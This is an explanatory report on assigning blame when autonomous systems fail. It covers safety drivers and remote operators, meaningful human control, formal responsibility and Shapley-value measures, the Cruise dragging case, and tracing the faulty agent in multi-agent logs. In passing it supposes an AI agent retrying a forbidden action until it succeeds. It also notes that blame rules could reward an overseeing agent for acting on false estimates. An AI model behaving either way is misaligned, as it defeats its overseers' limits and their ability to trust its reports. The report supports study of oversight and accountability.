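This would have been a clearer case of a crumple zone if Vasquez had been watching the road, had seen Herzberg, and had expected the car to brake as it had on earlier trips. She had in fact completed this route in self-driving mode 73 times. In that case, she might have had about a second left by the time she realised that the car was not braking, with no warning that the software was designed to wait before braking. It would have been unfair to put most of the blame on her.

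### Two tests of control

Elish does not say how much control a person needs before blame becomes fair. Meaningful human control, an idea from debates about autonomous weapons, helps to answer this. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) define it with two necessary conditions. They build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can prevent someone from responding to reasons, and a brainwashed person acts on a process that is not their own.

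The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure with software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave good results on its test pictures, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. The relevant reasons can belong to people other than the person at the controls. For a self-driving car, they include the traffic rules a society has adopted.

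The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. No one meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

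These conditions explain why having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is part of the process but has no meaningful control over it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their conditions to whole systems. To decide whether it is fair to blame a particular person, we can ask narrower versions:

1. **Tracking:** if this person had seen a good reason for the machine to act differently, could they have made it do so?
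2. **Tracing:** did this person understand, or have a fair chance to understand, what the machine would do with their input and that they would have to answer for it?

Vasquez easily passes the tracking test, since she could brake or steer at any time. She mostly passes the tracing test, because Uber had trained her on the software's limitations and her duty to intervene. It is less clear whether she knew about the silent delay.

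### The remote operator in Austin

Taken together, the Austin robotaxi and its remote operator failed to track the relevant reasons, since the car drove on when the law required it to wait.

The tracking test is harder to apply to the operator alone. The operator could convey a judgement to the car only by answering the question on the screen, and Waymo has not said whether a "Yes" would have kept the car waiting. If it would have, the operator passes the test, because a correct answer would have been enough. The prompt also asked two questions at once, so a "No" could mean two things, and the car could not respond differently to each.

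Tracing would require the operator to have known that the car might treat "No" as permission to pass, and how far it would check the answer against its own sensors. The NTSB notes that Waymo classes the car's software as Level 4, an industry category for systems that should handle failures and stop safely without a person's help. An operator who thought of the car that way might reasonably have believed it would never pass an extended stop arm, whatever they answered. The people at Waymo who wrote the prompt and dealt with the earlier violations were much better placed to see the danger.

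If the picture was clear and the operator was careless, it is fair to blame them for the wrong answer, but not for how the software used that answer or for Waymo's repeated trouble with school buses.

### Answering for a machine's decision

Unlike the Austin operator, who contributed to the decision, some workers have to defend decisions they did not make. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in the United States who used AI systems at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. The doctors could reject the software's suggestions and made the final decision, but the five bank workers could not overrule the automated system that approved or refused each loan, and they had to explain its decisions to customers. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry": a worker remains answerable for a decision after the authority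 to make it has moved to the machine.

A bank worker in this position fails the tracking test unless they can have a refusal reconsidered. Otherwise, even a customer's excellent reason to lend will change nothing. The study is small, and the researchers chose the three fields for their contrast, so it doesn't show how common this arrangement is. Having to explain a decision is also different from being blamed for it, though a disappointed customer may have nobody else to complain to.

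Designers can also leave a supervisor with a formal choice but very few options. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated drone through ten critical situations. Depending on the group, an AI system offered them six, four, two or one possible actions. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible. If that holds outside the laboratory, a company that restricts its supervisors' choices cannot count on them to notice that some responsibility has moved to the designers.

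### Oversight as cover

An organisation may benefit from having a reviewer who cannot do much. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) use the term for mentioning a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe, much as greenwashing makes a company appear environmentally friendly. They argue that the law can encourage this. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company has a reason to say a person was involved. They also quote the researcher Ben Green, who wrote in 2022 that oversight policies allow government agencies "to shirk accountability for any harms that result".

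Companies do have an incentive to add a reviewer to avoid blame, but Wilson and colleagues do not document a company that did so. They propose surveying how often reviewers override AI systems. That would help, although a low override rate could mean that the system is usually right. A better check would be to insert known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

A human reviewer can shield others from blame even if nobody planned it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a person who reviews 300 proposals a day from an AI agent that services loans, including proposals to freeze customers' accounts. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds per proposal. *Data Governance* concludes that such a reviewer does not satisfy the tracing condition, and that the approvals are evidence of badly designed oversight. This seems right for decisions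 that require reading a customer's file. But 96 seconds could be plenty for checking a name or a date, so the number of reviews alone does not prove that oversight is nominal.

### Does somebody have to be accountable?

A serious argument for naming one accountable person anyway is that if everyone can blame the system, nobody has a strong reason to be careful. A large company may treat a fine as a business cost, but few individuals would treat a criminal record so lightly. Elish accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, since machines cannot answer to society in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that some individuals are able and motivated to prevent harm, as well as to identify a culprit afterwards.

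But the threat of blame deters people only from things they can avoid. Punishing Vasquez may well persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, though it cannot put a second person in the car or make the car brake sooner. Uber made those changes 21 months before prosecutors charged Vasquez. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and no longer used the one-second delay. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing by then, and Polk had not yet ruled out charges against the company, so Uber may have acted partly out of fear that it would be prosecuted itself.

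*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) proposes strict liability for the people who configure AI agents, so that companies cannot escape responsibility by pointing to an agent's apparent autonomy. This would place the incentive to prevent harm closer to the people with control. But blame might still be unfair, because a junior engineer who enters settings chosen by a manager could become the next crumple zone, taking the blame for the manager's decision.

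For blame to be fair, the accountable person's powers have to match what they are accountable for. They would need:

- access to the relevant facts, including where the machine tends to fail and what it will do with their input;
- enough time to examine each case;
- a way to refuse, express doubt or stop the machine without being penalised for the delay;
- authority over staffing, software and whether the system runs at all, if they are to answer for repeated failures.

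A safety driver or remote operator could have everything on this list except the last item, and could then fairly be held accountable for their own conduct. Only someone senior could have that last power. At Uber's self-driving unit, the head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, so the same person was responsible for running the tests and for judging whether they were too dangerous. A separate safety manager who could halt testing would have been a fairer person to hold accountable for the move to one driver per car. If executives could overrule that manager, they would have to share the blame.

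## How can shares of blame be calculated?

If a safety manager and the executives above them share the blame for a death, we may still want to know how much each deserves. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have proposed several formulas for this. Most start with a model of what caused what, then calculate how much difference each party made, or believed it was making. The formulas often give different answers, even in simple cases.

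### Writing down what caused what

The usual starting point is a *structural causal model*, which is a list of variables with equations that give the value of each one in terms of others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses a forest fire as an example. There are three variables, each of which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't: lightning struck, an arsonist dropped a match, and the forest burned. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is

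fire = max(lightning, match)

If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is

fire = min(lightning, match)

The equations work only from cause to effect, so a volcano could set the forest alight without making anybody drop a match. To find out what would have happened without the match, we set "match" to 0, leave the other equations unchanged and recalculate. If lightning also struck, the dry forest still burns but the wet one doesn't.

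Whoever builds the model decides what to leave in the background. A fire needs oxygen, but few people would consider blaming the oxygen. The choice matters because a model can only show causes that it includes. As Halpern points out, a model of someone's lung cancer that has no variable for smoking cannot show that smoking caused it.

A common test for causation, the "but for" test, is whether the outcome would have happened without the act. This test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. In the dry forest, the lightning would have started the fire without the match, and the match would have started it without the lightning, so neither would count as a cause. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl therefore count an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some permitted change to the other facts. If the lightning had not struck, the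 fire would have depended on the match, so the match was a cause.

### How close was a party to being decisive?

In 2004, Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this idea into a number. A party's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's act. If the act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

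Suppose Mr B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. No single voter could have changed the result, but if five of his supporters had voted for his opponent, the score would have been 6–5 and each remaining supporter would have been decisive. The number of changed votes needed, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six supporters is decisive without any other vote changing, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If he wins 1,001–0, k is 500 and each voter's degree is 1/501.

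These degrees have no fixed total. In the 6–5 election, they add up to 6. This is useful in a case like Uber's crash in Tempe, where the driver and the company may each have been able to prevent the death, but it is a drawback when someone has to divide a bill between the parties.

Chockler and Halpern suggest that engineers could also use the degree of responsibility to find weak points, since the system cannot do without a component whose degree is 1. For example, a robotaxi might have three independent checks, any of which would make it stop for a school bus. When all three work, each has a degree of 1/3 for the safe stop, because the other two would have to fail before it became decisive. When all three fail, each has a degree of 1 for the violation, because any one of them would have prevented it by working. Adding a human reviewer as a fourth check therefore makes the car safer, but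 it also adds another party with the maximum degree of responsibility if every check fails.

The result can depend heavily on the details of the model. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model records only who threw, each has a degree of 1/2. If it also records whose rock hit, Billy's degree drops to 0. Suzy's rises to 1 if the model allows a scenario in which Billy throws accurately and still misses, but stays at 1/2 if we rule out that scenario as unrealistic.

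### What did the party believe?

The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a party should have expected, given what it believed before acting. To calculate it, we list the situations the party thought possible, work out its degree of responsibility in each, and average the results, weighting each situation by how likely the party thought it was.

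Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. They all fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, uses the same example to distinguish what someone did from what they had reason to expect.

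Suppose a remote operator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a bus has its signals on, and knows that if it does, answering "No" will send the car past it illegally. The operator's degree of blame for answering "No" is 0.1. If a proper look at the camera feed would have raised that estimate to 90 per cent, the degree of blame based on what the operator should have believed is 0.9.

Chockler and Halpern allow blame to be calculated from either what a person believed or what that person should have believed. They describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is 0 relative to what he believed, but high relative to what he would have believed if he had read the literature and taken a blood pressure reading. The formula does not determine which set of beliefs to use,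 so it cannot settle the dispute between Zimmerman and Sher over when ignorance is culpable.

### What would it have cost to act differently?

We usually blame people less if the alternative would have been very costly. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, include this in a measure they call *blameworthiness*. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, restate it in a slightly simpler form, which we can write as

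blameworthiness = d × (N − c) / N

Here d is how much more likely the person thought the harm was after what they did than after some alternative. If the alternative was no safer, d is 0. The extra cost of the alternative is c, which can include time, effort, emotional strain and danger. N, a number larger than any of the costs, determines how much c matters. We calculate the result for every alternative the person had and take the highest as their score. Someone who could have prevented a harm only by giving up their own life will score close to 0.

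For example, suppose an operator who answers at once leaves a 10 per cent chance of a violation, and looking for another 20 seconds would reduce it to 2 per cent. The difference, d, is 0.08. If the delay costs the operator 20 units and N is 100, blameworthiness is 0.08 × 80/100, or 0.064. If the company penalises slow answers, so that the same delay costs the operator 70 units, blameworthiness falls to 0.024. This seems right, and it is also a reason to examine the role of whoever set the penalty, who could probably have removed it at little cost.

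The weakness of the formula is that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave N to be chosen for each situation, so two people who agree about every fact could choose very different values. If we set N at 1,000, the operator scores 0.078 without the penalty and 0.074 with it, so the penalty hardly matters. The formula also ignores severity, unless we choose a larger N for worse harms. The same 8-point increase in risk gives the same d whether the harm is a traffic violation or a death.

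### Why the formula fails for groups

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recognised that their definition gives poor results when many people act together. Friedenberg and Halpern illustrate the problem with an example of 100 fishermen who live by a lake. If at least ten of them overfish this year, all the fish will die. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he thinks his own restraint would make no difference. They all overfish, and the fish die.

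Under the formula, d is close to 0 for every fisherman, so nobody is blameworthy. The fishermen's beliefs were correct, so we can't call them unreasonable. Yet as a group the fishermen clearly caused the loss and may have been able to prevent it. Companies whose AI agents all draw on the same limited service could be in the same position if each company expects the others to overload the service.

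Friedenberg and Halpern calculate the group's blameworthiness first. They compare the chance of the harm as things stood with the chance after some joint effort, such as installing sensors or fining anyone who overfishes. They then discount the difference by how much work and money it would have taken to organise that effort. If the fishermen have no common language, organising them may be so hard that the group is hardly blameworthy. The group is very blameworthy if a system of fines would have worked and taken little work or money to set up, even if nobody wanted to do it.

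They divide the group's blameworthiness among its members using the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share the gains from cooperation. If the parties join a group one at a time, each adds to the group's total by an amount that may depend on who is already there. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible joining orders.

Friedenberg and Halpern justify this rule mathematically with three requirements. The members' shares must add up to the group's total, swapping the members' names must not change the result, and a member who contributes more to the blameworthiness of every possible group must get at least as large a share. In 1985, H. Peyton Young proved that only the Shapley value meets all three.

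They try it out on a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Everyone agrees that the bill is a good one, but five members vote against it for reasons such as pleasing their constituents. In the basic case, a member who votes no believes that each colleague has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believes that every member who helps to lobby would raise that chance by 5 percentage points, at a cost of 100, and that changing her own vote would cost her 2,000. The results vary with her beliefs and her vote:

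| Member | Group's blameworthiness | Her own share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case: votes no | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Votes no, but changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Votes no, and thinks lobbying adds only 3 points per person | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

A member who could more easily have changed her vote gets a larger share, as we would expect. The member who votes yes still gets a small share, because she could have lobbied her colleagues. If the members think lobbying is less effective, the group as a whole is less blameworthy, but the individual's share rises slightly because her own vote matters more. The managers described earlier, who all opposed a launch that went ahead anyway, might also get a small share under this approach if they could easily have asked for a new vote.

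Some philosophers would reject the idea of dividing all the blame. Friedenberg and Halpern mention Cooper (1968), who compared collective responsibility to a good stew. The taste comes from how the ingredients combine, so we cannot assign a specific share of the flavour to the carrots. If blame is sometimes like this, shares that add up to a total are misleading. The analogy is weaker where we know what would have happened without each person's or machine's contribution, but in a network of interacting machines we often don't know this.

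### Two cars on a snowy junction

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the Shapley value to a crash in which chance plays a part. Two autonomous cars approach a junction in the snow, and they will crash only if both drive into it. Each can brake, but on the slippery road car 1 would still have a 0.2 chance of failing to stop, and car 2 a 0.6 chance. Neither car brakes, and they crash.

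To use the Shapley value, we need a number for every group of cars, including the empty group. Mu and Najib use the probability of a crash if the cars in the group do what they actually did, while any others do whatever would best prevent a crash. There are four groups:

- **Both cars.** Neither brakes, so a crash is certain. The value is 1.
- **Car 1 only.** Car 1 drives on and car 2 brakes, but car 2 slides into the junction with probability 0.6. The value is 0.6.
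- **Car 2 only.** Car 2 drives on and car 1 brakes, but car 1 slides with probability 0.2. The value is 0.2.
- **Neither car.** Both brake, and they crash only if both slide. The value is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12.

With two cars, there are only two possible orders of joining:

| Order | Car 1 adds | Car 2 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Car 1, then car 2 | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.40 |
| Car 2, then car 1 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.80 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
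| Average | **0.64** | **0.24** |

Car 1 gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because there would have been a 0.12 chance of a crash even if both cars had braked. Mu and Najib assign that part of the risk to the weather and call the remaining 0.88 the *attributable value*. If both cars had braked and crashed anyway, all four groups would have had a value of 0.12, so both cars would have had a share of 0.

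But the calculation takes each car's ability to stop as given. Suppose car 2 slides more often because its owner neglected the tyres, and that with good tyres it would have been as reliable as car 1. If we count maintenance as part of what car 2's side did, the best alternative for car 2 becomes braking on good tyres. The value for car 1 alone falls from 0.6 to 0.2, and the value for neither car falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Each side's share is now 0.48. Leaving out maintenance therefore halved the share of the side that neglected its tyres and increased the other side's share. Car 2's lack of control came from an earlier choice, as it did for the driver who knew about their epilepsy.

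Including maintenance in the model matters for design as well as for blame after the event. Mu and Najib also show how to compute stable strategies for machines that weigh rewards, such as a faster journey, against their expected share of responsibility. If the model left out maintenance, a car with bad tyres would have a weaker incentive to brake than a car with good ones.

### Dividing the blame for the Austin incident

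We can treat the Austin incident as a similar game if we assume, for illustration, that the Waymo car would have waited if the operator had answered "Yes", and that the violation needed both the operator's "No" and software that treated "No" as permission to go. The operator and the software together then have a value of 1, and any smaller group has a value of 0. Whoever joins last adds 1. Each is last in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/2.

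Now suppose we count Waymo's management as a third party, because it approved a prompt that combined two questions, and suppose that its approval was necessary too. Each party is last in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. The operator's share has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3, although we have learned nothing new about the operator.

The result therefore depends on who is counted, and people with an interest in the outcome could exploit this. If we treat Waymo as one party but list the operator, a shift supervisor and a trainer separately, and all four were necessary, Waymo's share is only 1/4. The school bus driver, whose stop was also necessary, is as much of a problem here as under Floridi's proposal. If we add the driver to the operator, the software and the management, each gets 1/4.

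Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, each necessary party has a degree of responsibility of 1 however many others we list, so responsibility isn't diluted. But the bus driver would also have a degree of 1, so we can't use their formula to identify the parties at fault either.

If we are unsure whether the operator's answer mattered, we can average over the possibilities. Suppose the operator and the software are the only players in the game, and the operator's share is 1/2 if a "Yes" would have kept the car waiting and 0 if not. A 60 per cent chance that it would have done so gives the operator an expected share of 0.6 × 1/2, or 0.3. Unlike 1/2, this figure accounts for our uncertainty, but its accuracy depends on the 60 per cent estimate.

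The calculation also gets harder as the number of parties grows. With 20 parties there are over a million possible groups, and with the roughly 70 operators on duty in Waymo's fleet there are more than a billion trillion. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Responsibility Research for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, warn that such methods do not scale well for that reason. One can estimate a Shapley value by sampling some of the orders, but someone still has to say what would have happened in each sampled case, which is usually harder.

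### No rule has every fair property

The Shapley value has rivals, and each has its own drawbacks. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare several rules for dividing blame in a team of machines. They define the total blame as the gap between the team's actual performance and the best it could have achieved. They then prove that no rule can have all four of these properties:

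- The shares add up to the whole gap.
- Parties that make an equal difference get equal shares.
- A party that makes no difference gets nothing.
- A party never gets more blame for acting better while the others' conduct stays the same.

The Shapley value lacks the last property. Triantafyllou and colleagues show this with two agents that jointly move a figure around a grid with some dangerous squares. One agent chooses the moves and sometimes makes mistakes. The other, like a supervisor, can override it but receives a small penalty each time. The overriding agent performs best when it accurately estimates how often its partner makes mistakes. But its Shapley share of the blame was not lowest when its estimate was accurate, so it could have reduced its blame by acting on a false estimate.

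This probably happens because the Shapley value also compares what the supervisor did with a case in which its partner acts as well as possible, which makes overriding look wasteful. A remote operator who often, and rightly, stops unreliable cars could also look wasteful. Using Shapley shares to evaluate staff or train AI agents might therefore discourage desired caution.

The *Banzhaf index* uses the same contributions as the Shapley value but gives every possible group equal weight, instead of every order of joining. The results are the same with two parties, but with more, the shares may add up to more than the total. A simpler rule, the *marginal contribution*, assigns each party blame for whatever it could have improved by itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a new rule, *average participation*. It takes what each possible group could have improved, divides that equally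 among the members who ever make a difference, and averages the results.

One of their tests involves four agents that all choose the wrong action. The team would have succeeded if at least a certain number of them had chosen the right one. If we count the loss as 1, the rules hand out the following amounts of blame in total:

| Agents needed for success | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
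|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |

Under marginal contribution, the agents' shares add up to four times the total blame when any single agent could have saved the team, and to zero when success needed two agents, as in the fishermen example. Average participation never assigns more than the total, and it satisfies a weaker version of the rule that better conduct should not increase blame. But when success depends on everyone, it leaves more than 90 per cent of the loss unassigned.

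The best rule for dividing blame depends on its purpose. If several companies have to pay for a damaged car, the shares should add up to the cost of the damage, and the Shapley value is a strong candidate. If the purpose is to improve conduct, it matters more that nobody can reduce their share by behaving worse.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also consider cases where investigators do not know exactly how each party behaves. They propose that no party should get more blame than it would if the investigators knew everything, and name this requirement after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their simulations, using the best estimate of each party's behaviour typically gave a party too much blame. A cautious method avoided this, but it assigned less and less blame as the uncertainty grew. Such a method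 might assign very little blame to the Austin operator, whose screen and instructions remain unpublished.

### When one decision leads to another

Most of these examples involve a single moment of choice, but real failures often develop over several steps. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic argue in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that some standard definitions give strange results in such cases.

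In one example, an assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water and takes the earlier one. If he would have done nothing later, removing that one act saves the victim, and his degree of responsibility is 1. If he would have tried again, we have to change two acts to save the victim, and his degree falls to 1/2, even though he was more determined to kill. An AI agent that keeps retrying a forbidden action until it succeeds would have its degree reduced in a similar way. The 2022 paper solves this by not counting a party's own further misdeeds in its favour, so the assassin's degree is 1 in both cases.

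In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, so the victim dies. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice was a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the result. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore exclude his choice by requiring that neither the causes nor the surrounding changes include anything unnecessary.

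Researchers tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, looking for the moves that had kept two simulated players from winning. Even in a short game that ended in a draw, they found 19 combinations of moves and surrounding conditions that would have led to a win. Which player appeared more responsible depended on how the researchers weighted these combinations. Correcting for the problems in the older definitions also changed the players' degrees of responsibility. The largest total change across 250 games was between 50 and 112 per cent, depending on the method. Changes of this size were not typical, but they are large enough to worry anyone who wants to use a single number in a real dispute.

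The bodyguard's case is hard because the assassin reacts to him. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extends structural causal models to situations where parties choose their strategies in response to each other. For example, if Waymo's cars had checked every answer more thoroughly, operators who knew this might have become less careful. A calculation that changes the software but keeps the operator's behaviour fixed would miss that. Such situations may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, so the question "what would have happened otherwise?" can have more than one answer.

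### A person and an AI system

In many workplaces, an AI system handles the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. For this arrangement, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, prefer sorting errors into types to calculating Shapley values, which they think can blame a party more simply because it did more of the work. They ask whether the person would have made the same error working alone, and whether the AI system asked for help:

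| | The AI system asked for help | The AI system did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone would have been right ("avoidable") | Not applicable | AI system and the designers of its rule for asking |
| The person alone would also have been wrong ("inevitable") | The person | AI system and the designers of its rule for asking |

One test of this method used chest X-rays to look for pneumonia. A weak AI model made the initial diagnosis, and a stronger model stood in for the doctor. There were 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The weak model had flagged only two of the 85 for review. By this method, the simulated doctor is therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors, and the AI model and the designers for the other 156. Because no doctors took part, these figures do not show how often real doctors would be at fault, but they illustrate how an overconfident system can leave a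 human reviewer with almost no opportunity to help.

The two "inevitable" boxes are harder to accept. If the AI system does not ask for help with a case the person would also have got wrong, asking would not have changed the outcome. Qi and colleagues still blame the system and its designers, because they think a trustworthy system should always consider asking. This may well be a good judgement, but it is based on duty rather than causes.

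But if the system does ask, the person takes all the responsibility, even when nobody could have handled the case, which could easily create a moral crumple zone. The scheme would also account poorly for Austin. If the operator would have misread the scene even when working alone, the operator would take all the responsibility, and the double question in the prompt would not count.

### What the numbers leave out

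All of these methods need judgements that they cannot supply, including judgements about *duties*. The school bus driver in Austin got a share of 1/4 because the calculation depended on whether a different act would have prevented the violation, not on whether the driver ought to have acted differently. We can fix this by assuming that anyone outside the group does their duty, instead of whatever would best prevent the harm. The bus driver did their duty by stopping and putting out the arms, so the driver makes no difference to any group and gets a share of 0. To do this for everyone, though, we would have to agree on what each party's duties were, and that is often the main point of dispute. Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge that their definition leaves out how far a party departed from accepted norms.

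Most of the formulas also leave out *intent*. Yazdanpanah and colleagues adapt an old puzzle in which one companion poisons a desert traveller's water canteen and another then empties it, so the traveller dies of thirst. If a model records only that both companions acted and that the traveller died, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it records that the traveller died of thirst, the companion who emptied the canteen has all the responsibility and the poisoner has none. Most people would still want to know whether the second companion was trying to kill the traveller or throwing away water he knew was poisoned, and they would hardly excuse the poisoner because someone else caused the death.

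Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately, and suggest that what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls blame is roughly their blameworthiness combined with intention. The omission may not matter much for a robotaxi or a remote operator, since few accidents are deliberate. It matters more when someone instructs an AI agent to do harm, or when a company knowingly accepts a danger to save money.

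People can also disagree about the model itself. Halpern regards this as an advantage, because they then argue about which model describes the world better, as lawyers already do informally. He is right that an assumption is easier to criticise once someone has written it down. But a company usually knows far more than outsiders about how its software responds to an answer, and can propose a model that suits it. In Austin, Waymo could treat the wording of its prompt as a background condition, like the oxygen in the forest, while the operator could treat it as something the company did. If both models counted the software separately, the operator's share would be 1/2 in Waymo's model and 1/3 in the operator's own.

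## How can investigators find out who or what failed?

Waymo and the Austin operator could each put forward a causal model that favours them, and choosing between the models takes evidence. Most of that evidence is in records that machines make and companies keep. Before anyone can divide the blame, investigators need to establish:

- **Who acted.** This includes which copy of a program acted, when thousands of copies are running.
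- **On whose authority.** Someone gave an instruction or permission, and it may or may not have covered the act.
- **What each party knew.** The relevant pictures, messages and instructions are the ones each party had when it acted, not the ones that turned up later.
- **Who was in control at each moment.** The times must be accurate enough to put handovers in order.
- **What passed between the parties.** Exact wording matters, as the double question in the Austin prompt showed.

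For Austin, the public has the prompt and the answer, but little evidence of what the operator knew or how much the answer controlled.

### When one company holds the records

On the night of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. The events took place in this order:

1. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of the Cruise car, and the driver fled.
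2. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped.
3. Its software mistook the crash for a side impact and began to pull over. It was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*, the safest state a machine can reach alone when it cannot continue.
4. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at around 7 miles per hour, before it stopped again.

The human driver was mainly to blame for the first two steps, but Cruise's software caused the last two. One of the car's side cameras had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software failed to keep track of them.

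Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. The staff at the meetings planned to play the video without describing what it showed. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to NHTSA, and showed journalists a video that ended before it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

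In 2024, California's utilities regulator imposed a $112,500 penalty on Cruise, and NHTSA imposed one of $1.5 million. That year Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with the US Department of Justice, in which it admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. Quinn Emanuel had earlier concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators, which is a reason to be cautious about inquiries that a company commissions into itself.

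All three penalties, about $2.1 million in total, were for withholding information, not for the injury. That is little for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing the permits cost Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Regulators learned of the omission only because a fuller video existed and another agency had heard about it. Had they accepted the incomplete account, the driver who fled would have taken almost all the blame.

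### Finding the faulty agent

When a team of AI agents fails, the owner may have a record of every message and still not know which agent went wrong. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues posed this as a research problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed tasks from 127 agent teams. For each task, experts identified the agent at fault and the decisive step, defined as the earliest error whose correction would have made the task succeed.

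The researchers then had language models look for the same answers by reading the whole log at once, by going through it one step at a time, or by repeatedly splitting it in two and keeping the half that seemed to contain the error. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5 per cent of cases. Accuracy in identifying the step was much lower, at 14.2 per cent.

Failures are hard to trace partly because a mistake can pass from one step to the next. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) describe a team that had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake passed into the final answer. Their method first estimates which earlier messages each step relied on, then checks whether the receiving agent used them faithfully. This helps to separate an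 agent that introduced an error from one that only repeated it. Finally, a model reads the whole log with these findings and chooses the step to blame.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?*, took another route and trained a small model together with the software around it. Both systems date from October 2026:

| Failed tasks | System | Right agent | Right step |
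|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams built by hand | Guo and colleagues | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| | Su and colleagues | 68.4% | 29.3% |
| Who&When, teams assembled by software | Guo and colleagues | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| | Su and colleagues | 62.2% | 44.7% |
| One type of team, with planted errors | Guo and colleagues | 84.0% | 80.9% |

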